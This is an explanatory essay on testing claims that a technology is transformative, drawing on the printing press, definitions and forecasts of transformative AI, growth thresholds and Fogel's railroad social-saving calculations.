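# How to judge whether a technology is transformative: its product, its production process and its spread through society

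## The three tests and the words they use

People call a technology transformative when it changes how a whole society lives and works, not just how one trade does its job. Historians apply the word to the steam engine, electricity and the printing press. Forecasters now use "transformative AI" to mean artificial intelligence that changes society by a very large amount, though they disagree about how large. Three tests cover most of what such a claim involves. The product test is whether the technology does something for its users that nothing else did. The cost test is whether anyone has a production process that makes it cheap. The diffusion test is whether people adopt it widely and rearrange their work, laws and habits around it.

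The printing press makes a useful first case, since it does rather badly on the product test and yet changed Europe.

### The printing press

Around 1450 Johannes Gutenberg, a goldsmith in Mainz, began printing books with movable metal type. Books were already ancient. European craftsmen already printed from carved woodblocks, according to *Historic trends in book production* by the research group AI Impacts. *The impact of the printing press in Europe* (2024), a set of lecture slides from Boston University, dates movable characters in China to about the year 1000. The first European printers may even have played down the novelty. In *The economic revolution in book design that went unnoticed*, the book historian Joran Proot reports a suggestion by the papermaker Timothy Barrett and colleagues that printers chose paper resembling parchment, the prepared animal skin of older books, to make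 their books look and feel familiar. Buyers seem to have treated printed books as replacements for handwritten ones. A count of dated manuscripts on the website History of Information drops from 1,035 for 1466–70 to 309 for 1486–90, while printed output climbed.

Some historians rate the product more highly. Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold, in an article for LSE Business Review, quote Usher's 1929 judgement that printing gave the world "a new and superior product", more accurate and refined than handwork. That is partly right, but a reader in 1460 could get a Bible from a scribe, and the printer's main advantage over the scribe was lower cost.

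Printing was much faster and cheaper than copying by hand. For one large manuscript of saints' lives, finished in 1464, Proot gives a copying rate of about four pages every three days. In that time, a press could print several hundred copies each of twelve such pages. In Florence in 1483, the Ripoli press charged three florins for 1,025 copies of a translation of Plato's dialogues, where a scribe would have charged one florin for a single copy. Our World in Data calculates from these prices that the cost per copy fell 341-fold.

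Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, estimates that the real price of books fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, far less than a 341-fold fall. Paper probably explains part of the gap, because printers had to buy it however fast the press ran. In Christophe Plantin's sixteenth-century workshop, paper made up 60 to 65 per cent of the cost of a book, according to Proot. At that share, even free typesetting and presswork would have cut the cost by at most 40 per cent.

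So the cost test has to include paper as well as type. Paper was getting cheaper before Gutenberg was born, and its price kept falling. In the city of Basel's accounts, it fell by about half between 1402 and 1500, while the price of a hide barely changed. Four printshops in the German town of Speyer used some six million sheets between 1471 and 1500. Parchment could never have met that demand, because it was a by-product of raising animals for meat and milk. The economist Tim Harford argues in *What we get wrong about technology*, an essay on the Institute of Economic Affairs' site, that Gutenberg printed some Bibles on parchment, but printing in bulk does not pay without a cheap surface to print on.

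Estimates of how far book prices fell depend on the series used. Dittmar and Seabold find that prices fell by 2.4 per cent a year for more than a century after Gutenberg, or 1.7 per cent once they allow for changes in content and format. Even the lower rate compounds to a fall of about four-fifths in a hundred years. The evidence is weakest for the period before printing. AI Impacts points out that the standard series for England has only 32 price quotations from before 1450, too few to show whether the press changed the trend or continued a decline that paper had begun.

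Estimates of output are also rough, but the change is clearer. *Charting the "Rise of the West"* (Buringh and Van Zanden, 2009) reconstructs European book production from library catalogues and surviving manuscripts. It estimates that Western Europe produced about three million books in 1550 alone, more than all the manuscripts of the fourteenth century. AI Impacts used the same estimates to calculate that the time output took to double fell from 104 years to 43.

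Diffusion is the spread of a technology through society. By 1500 printers had set up presses in 205 European cities, although 40 of the 100 largest still had none. Type-casting needed a precise alloy of lead, tin and antimony, and the men who knew the recipe had mostly trained with Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices. Nobody is known to have published a full description until 1540. Equipment was another obstacle, since a full set cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years.

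As print spread, cities opened schools that taught from printed grammars. Starting with an arithmetic printed at Treviso in 1478, publishers brought out hundreds of manuals that taught merchants currency conversion, interest and, later, double-entry bookkeeping. Dittmar and Seabold found that Protestant ideas spread further in cities where several printers were already competing when Martin Luther published his theses in 1517. Those cities were also more likely to pass laws providing for public schooling and welfare. The printing press was much the same everywhere, so the difference between cities must come from the market around it.

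Economists have looked for the printing press's effect in national statistics and found almost none. Their usual measure is total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. To calculate its growth, they subtract from output growth the part that growth in labour and capital can account for, and credit the rest to technology. A small industry barely affects the result. If books account for one-thousandth of all spending, a two-thirds fall in their cost raises total factor productivity by only about a tenth of one per cent.

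Dittmar objects that this arithmetic leaves out what people did with the books. He compared cities instead, using population as a stand-in for prosperity because income figures do not exist. Cities that had presses by 1500 had grown no faster than others in the previous century. By 1600 they were about a fifth larger than they would have been if they had grown like similar cities without presses. Printers might have picked places that were about to boom, so Dittmar also estimated the effect using distance from Mainz, which helped determine where printers arrived early but was not significantly related to earlier growth. This gave a much bigger effect, 78 percentage points of extra growth, with a wide margin of error. Ports gained most, which fits the account of merchants' manuals, though the port comparison includes only 16 printing cities.

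A technology can pass the diffusion test through harmful effects as well as good ones. Print helped to spread the religious conflict behind the wars that emptied many German cities in the seventeenth century, and Dittmar thinks the damage may have offset some of print's economic gains.

### Invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion

Writers on technology use four words for the steps in a technology's history. Invention is working out something new. Innovation, in the economist's sense, is first putting it to commercial use. Adoption is the decision of one person or organisation to use it. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through a society, together with the changes in organisation, law and habit that the spread requires. Gutenberg's method of casting type was an invention, and selling printed Bibles was an innovation. The printers who opened shops in Rome in the late 1460s were adopters.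 The people who bought their books were also adopters, in another sense, so adoption can look very different depending on whether one counts presses or readers.

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter deserves only part of the credit that economists commonly give him for the sequence from invention to innovation to diffusion, as the historian Benoît Godin (2013) shows in *Invention, Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation*. Schumpeter separated invention, an intellectual act that he thought unimportant for economics, from innovation, a firm's decision to put something new to use. He then discussed the rivals who copy the innovator and the resulting booms and disturbances, but he used the word "diffusion" only once.

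The idea that invention comes first and diffusion second is older and comes from anthropology. Nineteenth-century scholars had argued over whether distant societies had invented similar tools and customs separately or whether these had spread from one place. In 1923 Clark Wissler turned the two explanations into consecutive stages. Five years later R. B. Dixon added that an invention nobody else takes up remains "merely a personal eccentricity". The economists Yale Brozen and Rupert Maclaurin proposed their own sequences around 1950, and a 1968 version by Edwin Mansfield became the convention. Mansfield used "diffusion" to mean the replacement of old techniques by new ones within firms, so his version leaves out the schools, churches and law courts that matter so much in the case of print.

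The sequence is also too neat, because technologies change as they spread. The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski held that people always rework what they borrow, and printers did. In the Southern Netherlands, they printed runs of 100 to 300 copies in the fifteenth century and 1,250 or more in the sixteenth, and they moved to thinner paper. The technology whose effects Dittmar measured for 1600 was no longer quite the one Gutenberg had invented, so a judgement on any of the three tests needs to state the date it applies to.

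### Product, process and a confusion between them

Schumpeter also named five kinds of innovation in *The Theory of Economic Development*: a new good, a new method of production, a new market, a new source of materials and a new way of organising an industry. Printing had a little of each, including new organisation, since it was among the first European industries that profit-seeking firms ran outside the guilds. Later writers used the first two most. A product innovation is a good or service that is new or does something new for its user. A process innovation is a new way of making or delivering something, usually at lower cost.

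"Process" can mean either the process that makes the technology itself cheap, as type-casting and papermaking did for the printed book, or the technology's use in making something else, as when a merchant used a printed table of interest to price a loan. Only the first meaning belongs to the cost test. The merchant's use of the table falls under the product test (did it let him do anything he could not do before?) and the diffusion test (how many merchants worked this way, and what changed in trade as a result?).

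Mixing up the two meanings can reverse a verdict. If the technology is the printed book, the press is part of its production process, and the book does well on the cost test. If the technology is the press itself, the relevant figure is the price of presses and type, which was still several years' wages in the early 1500s. Either is reasonable to study, but an argument that switches between them will go wrong. This happens easily with machines, because one firm's product is often part of the next firm's production process.

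### Where the tests come from, and why one is not enough

The three tests came from different fields. Economic historians developed ways to compare a technology with the next best alternative. Economists and engineers studied how production costs fall. Anthropologists and sociologists studied how new things spread, but Godin observes that they usually had little interest in where those things came from. The American sociologist William Ogburn was a partial exception. *Innovation Without the Word* (Godin, 2010) describes how he studied the origins, diffusion and effects of technology together for more than thirty years.

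Karel Mulder writes in *Technology & the Future*, a course reader from Delft, that early American forecasts typically predicted the path of a technology and ignored its social consequences. Technology assessment grew out of criticism of that habit in the 1960s. Mulder's example is the contraceptive pill. Its first effect was more convenient and reliable contraception, which a product test would detect. Greater sexual freedom followed, then more venereal disease, and then a return to the condom, which nobody would have predicted from the pill's properties.

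The concept of a general-purpose technology combines some of these ideas. It means a technology that people use across the economy, keeps improving and prompts many further innovations. Electricity is the standard example. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey give six criteria for such a technology and warn against relying on a single test.

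Hydrogen fuel cells, for instance, have many of the features that could make a technology important across the economy, but nobody has yet made them efficient enough for most of the economy to adopt, so the product test alone would overrate them. The economic historian Alexander Field gave two examples in which the number of uses is a poor guide to a technology's effects. The cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seed, did one job and arguably had large effects on productivity and much else, whereas the felt-tip pen has countless uses and made little difference. Bekar and colleagues answer that the pen has many close substitutes, which give nearly the same result at nearly the same cost. The pen is cheap and found everywhere, which would satisfy the cost test and much of the diffusion test, but without it people would write with something else.

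## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Anyone who calls a technology transformative should first say what it will transform, by how much and by when. Forecasters often leave out at least one of these. The *State of AI Report 2026*, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich, made nine predictions for the next twelve months, and the last was simply "AGI 2027". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, but writers define it differently and Benaich did not give his definition. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), objects that nobody will know how to mark the prediction a year later. Benaich normally marks his own predictions, and he scored the previous year's ten as two right, five partly right and three wrong. When a prediction has several conditions, he requires all of them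 to be met, but "AGI 2027" has none for him to check.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives a definition of AGI that is much easier to apply. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job, and must cost no more to run than five times the equivalent human labour. The institute asked a panel of experts how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median answer was 80 per cent, and the median date, if it happens at all, was 2050.

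That definition covers the product and its cost but not its diffusion, since a company could satisfy it with a system that hardly anyone used. Writers who prefer the term "transformative AI" mostly want to describe the effect on society instead.

### Comparisons with past revolutions

The best-known definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The AI need not resemble a human mind. A system that only sped up science could qualify if it sped science up enough.

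Karnofsky thought this left too much to judgement and added a more detailed definition with three alternatives, any one of which is enough:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI that could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or earned more than half of its wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers.
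- A technology that is itself AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, and becomes the main driver of such a transition.

The alternative about jobs comes closest to a usable test, partly because Karnofsky fixed the year. The investor Vinod Khosla has proposed a similar threshold, AI that can do 80 per cent of the tasks in 80 per cent of jobs. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2024 draft, the economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal object that the tasks people do change as machines take some over. Machines probably already do more than 80 per cent of what people did for a living in 1800. Forecasters can avoid this problem by counting the tasks of a stated year. But the alternative about jobs still covers only what AI could do, and the other two depend on a later conclusion about what drove a historical transition, which historians could take decades to reach. Karnofsky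 accepts that both definitions leave room for judgement and that neither strictly implies the other.

Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser found that most people who encountered the definition took it to mean a far smaller change than intended, perhaps because consultants and officials talk so freely of a "fourth industrial revolution". His *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* charts six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. The change after the first industrial revolution was much larger than the changes around the Black Death, the two world wars or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions.

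Muehlhauser's note also shows that a forecast can be hard to test even when it gives a date. Open Philanthropy gave at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036. Muehlhauser explains that the effects need not have arrived by then, so long as they are more or less locked in. Two people in 2036 could therefore agree on what had happened so far and still disagree about whether AI had become transformative.

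Speed also causes confusion. In their 2024 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say Karnofsky requires the transition to happen much faster than the earlier ones, but his definition has no such condition. If AI changed the world as much as steam and factories did and took 150 years to do so, it would meet Karnofsky's definition but not the economists' version.

Other definitions are looser. Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, wrote in 2018 of AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". Adding power is useful because a technology could upset the balance between states without changing incomes. But *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) points out that this definition leaves "radical" undefined. The paper also quotes a 2018 definition by Michael Horowitz that covers any AI able to go beyond a narrow task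 but short of superintelligence, which means AI could count as transformative without changing society at all.

### Growth thresholds

Economists have tried to replace the historical comparison with a number. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) uses total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital). According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the paper counts AI as transformative if it raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average. The growth could come from new products, new ways of making things, abundant machine thinking or new kinds of organisation. A forecaster would still have to choose a country and a period for the average, and a single multiple from the range, because readers could disagree about whether growth at four times the average met the threshold.

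The 2024 draft also reports a much higher threshold of 30 per cent annual growth in real output, about ten times the average of the industrial age.

Annual growth rates are hard to picture, so it helps to convert them into doubling times. An economy that grows at a rate *g* each year is (1 + *g*)^*T* times its original size after *T* years. Setting this equal to 2 gives the doubling time, *T* = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*).

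| Annual growth | Years to double | Size after ten years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35.0 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 14.2 | 1.6 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |

An economy growing at 2 per cent a year doubles about twice in seventy years. At 30 per cent a year, it would be more than a hundred times larger after eighteen years. Growth in the industrial age never came near this rate, so the Industrial Revolution, which Karnofsky's definition uses as its benchmark, would fail the 30 per cent threshold.

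The two economic thresholds also measure different things, growth in total factor productivity and growth in output. RAND, an American research organisation, divides growth in output per hour into three parts: better-qualified labour, more capital per worker and total factor productivity. If AI raised total factor productivity growth from 1 per cent a year to 5 per cent, the top of the range that Brynjolfsson and colleagues give, output would grow faster than 5 per cent, because firms buy more equipment when equipment becomes more productive. In the standard textbook model, with a constant workforce that receives two-thirds of all income, long-run output growth is total factor productivity growth divided by two-thirds, or 7.5 per cent here. The economy would double roughly every ten years. AI would have passed the productivity threshold, but output growth would be only a quarter of the 30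 per cent that the other threshold requires.

Conversely, a society's output could grow very quickly even if total factor productivity did not rise. If machines could do all the work, twice as many machines would produce twice as much, so a society could grow this way by putting most of its output into building more of them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have also described transformative AI by its abilities. For a conference in September 2025, they asked other economists to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. It means millions of systems at least as good as the brightest people in almost every intellectual field, each working 10 to 100 times faster. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarise a paper by Ben Jones on why such systems might not produce explosive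 growth. Physical experiments take time, regulators have to approve new products, and people have to adopt them. So AI could meet the conference's description without reaching either growth threshold.

Diane Coyle and John Poquiz argued at the same conference that gross domestic product, the usual measure of output, misses free digital goods and many improvements in quality. If AI gave everyone an excellent free tutor, measured output might hardly rise. Someone who expects that kind of benefit should name a measure of learning rather than of growth.

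### Irreversible change at three levels

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone instead ask whether a society could reverse the change. Their core condition is "practically irreversible change" in the course of human life and progress. In the definition they adopt, an irreversible change lasts a long time, is impossible or extremely costly to undo, and creates, destroys or damages something that has no functional equivalent. They add "practically" because nobody can prove that a change is permanent. A change qualifies if no motivated group could reverse it with the will, knowledge and resources available at the time.

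Electricity is their clearest case. If a country tried to give it up, hospitals and trade would fail and a great many people would probably die. They also discuss the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from 1878 and has survived although many people think other layouts are better. It is hard to dislodge, but it seems to fail the part about functional equivalents because the other layouts do the same job. The felt-tip pen did badly in the previous section for the same reason.

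They then separate two dimensions. Breadth is how many parts of life a change reaches, and extremity is how large the change is for its time. Combining these with irreversibility gives three levels of transformative AI:

- **Narrowly transformative AI** could irreversibly change one domain, such as education or warfare. Their historical parallel is the effect of nuclear weapons on war.
- **Transformative AI** could irreversibly change most important parts of life. The parallels are electricity and the internal combustion engine, and a widespread rise in productivity would be a key sign.
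- **Radically transformative AI** could also change the main measures of human progress and well-being as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

Karnofsky's "transformative AI" therefore belongs at their top level. AI on the scale of electricity, which they call simply "transformative", would not meet his definition, so two people can use the same phrase to mean different levels.

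Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found no single past technology that fits the top level. Historians disagree about how much of the Industrial Revolution to credit to steam, and most changes on that scale seem to have come from clusters of technologies. They suggest that AI might itself be a cluster, since language systems, machine vision and robot learning share methods but have different uses. That is reasonable, but a forecaster who counts all of these as one technology is making a prediction that is more likely to come true than one about a single kind of system.

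The levels are better for describing a claim than for scoring it. All three depend on what AI has the *potential* to do, because no one can be sure in advance what it will do. But if nothing has changed after thirty years, a believer can say that the potential is still there. Irreversibility is also hard to observe soon after a change, so a forecaster can use duration as a rough substitute, for instance by requiring that the change last at least ten years.

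### The Technological Richter Scale

The forecaster Nate Silver proposed a ten-level scale of technological impact in the book *On the Edge*, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it at length in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. Silver modelled it on the logarithmic scale for earthquakes, so each level stands for ten times as much impact as the one below and is about a tenth as common.

| Level | What it means | Silver's examples |
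|---|---|---|
| 1 | A half-formed thought | An idea in the shower |
| 2 | An idea someone carries out but never spreads | A family's method of brining chicken |
| 3 | An idea that enters the official record | A patent or prototype |
| 4 | An invention that somebody pays for | A commercial sale |
| 5 | A commercial success that is important in its category | Cool Ranch Doritos |
| 6 | A candidate for technology of the year, with some effects outside its field | Post-it notes (low), the video recorder (high) |
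| 7 | One of the decade's leading inventions, with a measurable effect on daily life | Credit cards (low), social media (high) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century, disruptive throughout society | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press |
| 10 | A technology that begins a new epoch for the planet | AI taking humanity's dominant position |

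Silver also puts nuclear weapons at level 9, while calling them an odd case.

Mowshowitz likes the scale but disputes many of the rankings. Silver places the blockchain, the shared digital ledger behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6. Mowshowitz ran polls that matched the blockchain against several of Silver's 6s, and it lost so badly that he moved it down to a low 6 at best. He also cites an AI model's estimate that microwaves have saved people $4.5 trillion worth of time, compared with a total cryptocurrency market value of about $2 trillion. He thinks credit cards deserve more than a low 7, and in his polls electricity easily beat cars and the internet, although all three are 8s.

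Polls of one blogger's readers are weak evidence about history, but the disputes show a defect in Silver's scale. Silver never says what quantity increases tenfold between levels, and no instrument measures inventions the way a seismograph measures earthquakes. The labels in the upper half, from the year to the decade to the century, describe how rarely such a technology appears rather than how much effect it has. The best invention of a quiet century might have less effect than the third best of a busy one.

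Silver's scale and the economists' thresholds can give very different results for the same technology. Silver ranks the printing press at level 9, above electricity, while a ranking by measured productivity would put electricity well ahead. Economists have found almost no trace of the press in total factor productivity, so by that measure it falls far short of a threshold of three to five times normal growth. Someone who cares more about religion, schooling and the spread of ideas would still agree with Silver.

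### What a panel of experts expects by 2040

Despite its faults, the scale gives forecasters a common set of answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute has now used it twice. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, launched in June 2025, has 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In the first survey, it asked everyone to divide 100 per cent among the levels that AI's impact might reach by 2040. Experts gave an average of 32 per cent to level 9 or above.

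The institute repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Experts now gave a probability of 35 per cent to level 8, 24 per cent to level 9 and 11 per cent to level 10. Superforecasters gave 34, 23 and 8.5 per cent. So the average expert thought it about 70 per cent likely that AI would at least match electricity or the internet, and 35 per cent likely that it would at least match the printing press.

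Comparing two averages can mislead if different people answer each time, so the institute also followed the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both surveys. The experts' mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the share of them who thought level 8 most likely grew from 38 to 53 per cent. The superforecasters' mean rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The mean for members of the public who answered twice barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. Of the participants, 74 per cent stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15 per cent went up by more than one and 11 per cent came down by more than one.

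A mean of about 8 makes the panel sound more settled than it is. Suppose Silver's factor of ten is exact, so that technologies at levels 8, 9 and 10 have impacts of 1, 10 and 100. Weighting these by the experts' probabilities gives 0.35 + 2.4 + 11, or nearly 14 times the impact of a level 8 technology. Four-fifths of that total comes from the 11 per cent chance of level 10. The factor of ten is too uncertain to rely on the figure of 14, but summarising the forecast as "about as big as electricity" leaves out most of the impact the panel expects.

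The panel's forecasts may be too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less. One of the panel's own forecasts fits this pattern. The median expert predicted that, by the end of 2026, the longest software task AI could complete 80 per cent of the time would be one that takes a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. These forecasts are about what AI can do, though, and experts who underestimate that might still overestimate how quickly AI will change society.

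*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's next survey, conducted in May and June 2026, which includes a good example of a precisely worded question. Forecasters gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the *initial public release* of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but the institute did not count this because Anthropic had already released them. Someone who had predicted only that governments would "clamp down on AI" could have claimed to be right.

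### A template for a testable claim

A forecaster can put these lessons into one form and fill in the words in italics:

> By *date*, *technology* will have changed *measure* in *place or group* from *starting level* to at least *threshold*, for at least *length of time*, compared with what would have happened without it. *Named source or judge* will decide. The probability that this claim is true is *number* per cent.

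Claims about the past can be stated in the same way. A historian might claim that by 1600 printing with movable type had made European cities with a press in 1500 at least 10 per cent more populous than they would otherwise have been. Dittmar's estimate of about 20 per cent would support the claim. The historian has defined the technology as the press and its type, so nobody can redefine it as the printed book partway through the argument.

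Most public claims about AI leave several of the blanks empty. In July 2026 Forbes (2026) reported a statement, organised by Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and others, that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, and that this could drive a transformation of the economy "larger than the Industrial Revolution" in a vastly shorter time. The signatories specify what could change, the economy, and roughly how much. They give a period of ten years for the increase in AI's power but no date for the transformation. "Could" might mean a probability of 2 per cent or 90 per cent. One signatory might have in mind an economy that doubles every fourteen years, and another one that doubles in under three.

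A signatory who wanted to be held to account might instead write: "By the end of 2045, AI will have raised growth in real world output to at least 15 per cent a year for five years running, where I would otherwise expect about 3 per cent. I will use the World Bank's figures to settle the claim, and I give it a 10 per cent probability." These numbers are only illustrative. The 3 per cent would be the hardest part to check because nobody will observe the world without AI, so a careful forecaster would write down how they arrived at it before the results came in.

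## Testing the product: does it do what nothing else could?

A testable claim compares what happened with what would have happened without the technology. The product test makes that comparison for one product at a time. An analyst names the job the product does for its users, finds the next best way of doing that job at the same time and place, and measures how much worse off people would be if they had to use the alternative. Analysts usually measure this loss in money, but they can also measure it in hours, lives or errors. Economic historians have argued for sixty years about how to do this for the American railroads, and their dispute is still the best guide to the method.

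### Naming the job

How we describe a technology's job can decide the result of this test in advance. The electric telegraph had plenty of alternatives if its job was to carry messages, since ships and horses also did that, but it had none if its job was to carry a message across the Atlantic within minutes. Both descriptions are true, but the second includes the speed that merchants were paying for.

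An analyst can also describe the job too narrowly. Ding and Dafoe (2021) point out in *Engines of Power* that factories saved little energy when they simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The main gains came later, when factories gave each machine its own motor instead of driving them all from a central shaft. Steam was a close substitute for electricity for turning the shaft, but a very poor one for powering each machine separately.

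The economic historian Joel Mokyr distinguishes macroinventions, radical ideas without a clear precedent, from microinventions, small improvements to techniques already in use. Macroinventions often do a new job and microinventions often do an old one better, but not always. Casting movable type was a radical idea in fifteenth-century Europe, yet it produced books, which readers already had. Decades of small improvements to batteries and chips eventually gave people something new, a telephone they could carry in a pocket.

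When a product does an old job, the analyst can estimate in money how much better it is than the alternative. A product that does a wholly new job is harder to value because the alternative has no price. The analyst then has to ask how people managed before they had the product, and how much they would have paid to avoid going back.

### Fogel's railroads

In 1960 many historians thought the United States could not have grown as it did without railroads. The economist W. W. Rostow called the railroads' influence "decisive". Railroads did overtake boats, which carried six times as much freight as railroads in 1851–52 but only a fifth as much by 1889.

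The economic historian Robert Fogel replied that such figures show which technology replaced the other, but not how much anyone gained from the change. In *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* (Fogel, 1962), he imagines a Chicago merchant who makes nine cents on a bushel of wheat. If a railroad gets the bushel to market for two cents less, the merchant's profit rises by 22 per cent, so all the merchants switch from boats to railroads. But the total saving on wheat would be only $3.3 million a year, in an economy that produced about $12 billion.

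Fogel called the quantity he wanted the social saving. It is the extra cost society would have borne by using the next best alternative instead:

> Social saving = (cost per unit of the alternative − cost per unit of the technology) × quantity used with the technology

If a million people pay $8 for something that would otherwise have cost them $10, the social saving is $2 million. Leunig (2010) notes in *Social savings* that the same calculation can also cover benefits missing from national income, such as time saved on leisure trips, if the analyst can estimate what travellers would pay for them.

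Fogel started with the railroads' shipments of wheat, corn, beef and pork in 1890 from the big markets of the Midwest to the East and South. He first supposed that wagons were the only alternative. Moving a ton one mile cost about 25 cents by wagon and less than a cent by rail. Hauling 12.7 million tons of wheat and corn 900 miles by wagon would have cost an extra $2.86 billion. Including livestock and road-building, Fogel put the total at about $4 billion, or more than a third of national output.

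But all the big Midwestern markets were on navigable water. Shipping a ton of wheat one mile between Chicago and New York cost 0.139 cents by boat and 0.523 cents by train. Water routes were longer, averaging 1,574 miles against 926 by rail in a sample of thirty, but freight charges would still have been $38 million lower without the railroads. Merchants had other reasons to prefer trains, and Fogel put a price on each.

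| Extra cost of doing without long-distance railroads, 1890 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Freight charges | −38 |
| Cargo lost on the way | 6 |
| Moving cargo from one vessel to another | 16 |
| Larger stocks, because boats were slow and stopped in winter | 48 |
| Wagons to cities away from the water | 20 |
| Canals and river works at taxpayers' expense | 18 |
| **Social saving** | **70** |

The largest item shows how to price something that looks unmeasurable. Earlier writers had treated slow boats and frozen canals as decisive objections to water transport. Fogel reasoned that eastern cities could have coped by storing more food. He allowed one month's extra supply for the slower journey and five months' for the winter closure, worth $297 million altogether. At 6 per cent interest, tying up that money would have cost about $18 million a year, and storage another $30 million.

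The total of $70 million is 0.6 per cent of national output, though Fogel gave the figure as "about 1 per cent". If the trains had carried everything free, the saving would still have been only 1.3 per cent of output. He calculated that losing 1 per cent of output would have set the economy back by about three months.

Fogel's 1964 book added the journey from the farm to the first market, where railroads mostly replaced wagons. He assumed that without railroads, land more than 40 miles from navigable water might have gone out of use. The railroads' value to that land could not exceed its annual rent, which he put at $154 million. For farms nearer the water, he added $94 million in extra transport costs. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013) report in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* that this brought his figure for all farm products to 2.7 per cent of national output.

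Fogel then roughly extended the estimate to other freight, though not to passengers, and got at most 4.7 per cent. He concluded that railroads had been useful but not indispensable.

### The critics

Fogel intended his figures as upper limits, because the formula assumes that people would have shipped the same goods between the same places at any price. At higher prices, some farmers would have moved closer to their customers, and some goods would not have been shipped. Boyd and Walton objected in 1972 that this assumption overstates the benefit, and Fogel later agreed. If people spend a fixed sum on transport and buy less when it costs more, his agricultural estimate falls by 28 per cent.

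The social saving overstates the gain more as the fall in price gets larger. Leunig compares it with consumer surplus, the usual economic measure of how much buyers gain. If buyers again spend a fixed sum, their gain is 95 per cent of the social saving when the price falls by 10 per cent, 69 per cent when it falls by 50 per cent, and 26 per cent when it falls by 90 per cent.

In an extreme case, the Ripoli press charged three florins per quire, a section of folded sheets, to print 1,025 copies of Plato. Scribes would have charged 1,025 florins, so the social saving is 1,022 florins per quire. But readers with three florins to spend on a quire would have bought only three handwritten copies. By Leunig's formula, printing was worth between 17 and 18 florins per quire to them. The social saving is therefore most reliable for microinventions, which make a popular product somewhat cheaper, and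 can be far too high for macroinventions.

Other critics thought Fogel's figures too low. Paul David argued in 1969 that cheap transport lets firms sell to more people and that some firms produce more cheaply as they grow. He suggested that the full benefit might be ten times the social saving, but gave no examples of industries where this happened. Leunig gives the example of Sears, a mail-order company whose 1897 catalogue ran to 786 pages. Sears needed fast, reliable delivery all over the country, which canals could not provide.

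Peter McClelland questioned the inputs to the formula. Fogel used prices because records of costs are rare, but a price can fall just because a company accepts a lower profit, in which case its customers gain only what its owners lose. Fogel also assumed that boats could have carried far more freight at the 1890 rates. The Erie Canal carried 3.2 million tons that year and had room for 10 million, but without railroads it might have had to carry as much as 13 million. Congestion would have raised the cost of canal transport, although heavier traffic might have justified larger and cheaper boats.

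The formula also takes the economy of 1890 as given, so it cannot show whether railroads helped move Americans from farms into factories. Its result depends a good deal on judgement. Albert Fishlow, another careful economic historian, used the same method for the same year and got about twice Fogel's figure.

### Later estimates

Better maps and faster computers have let economists replace some of Fogel's assumptions with measurements. Donaldson and Hornbeck calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of American counties in 1870 and 1890. They used these routes to work out each county's "market access", which rises when trade with other counties, especially populous ones, becomes cheaper. As the railroads spread, each 1 per cent increase in a county's market access raised the value of its farmland by about 1.1 per cent.

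The published version of the study (2016) estimates that removing every railroad in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 60 per cent. That is an annual loss of about 3.2 per cent of national output, a little more than Fogel's figure for agriculture. By the same method, losing *all* the country's farmland would have reduced output by only 5.35 per cent, so farming alone could never have shown that the whole economy depended on railroads.

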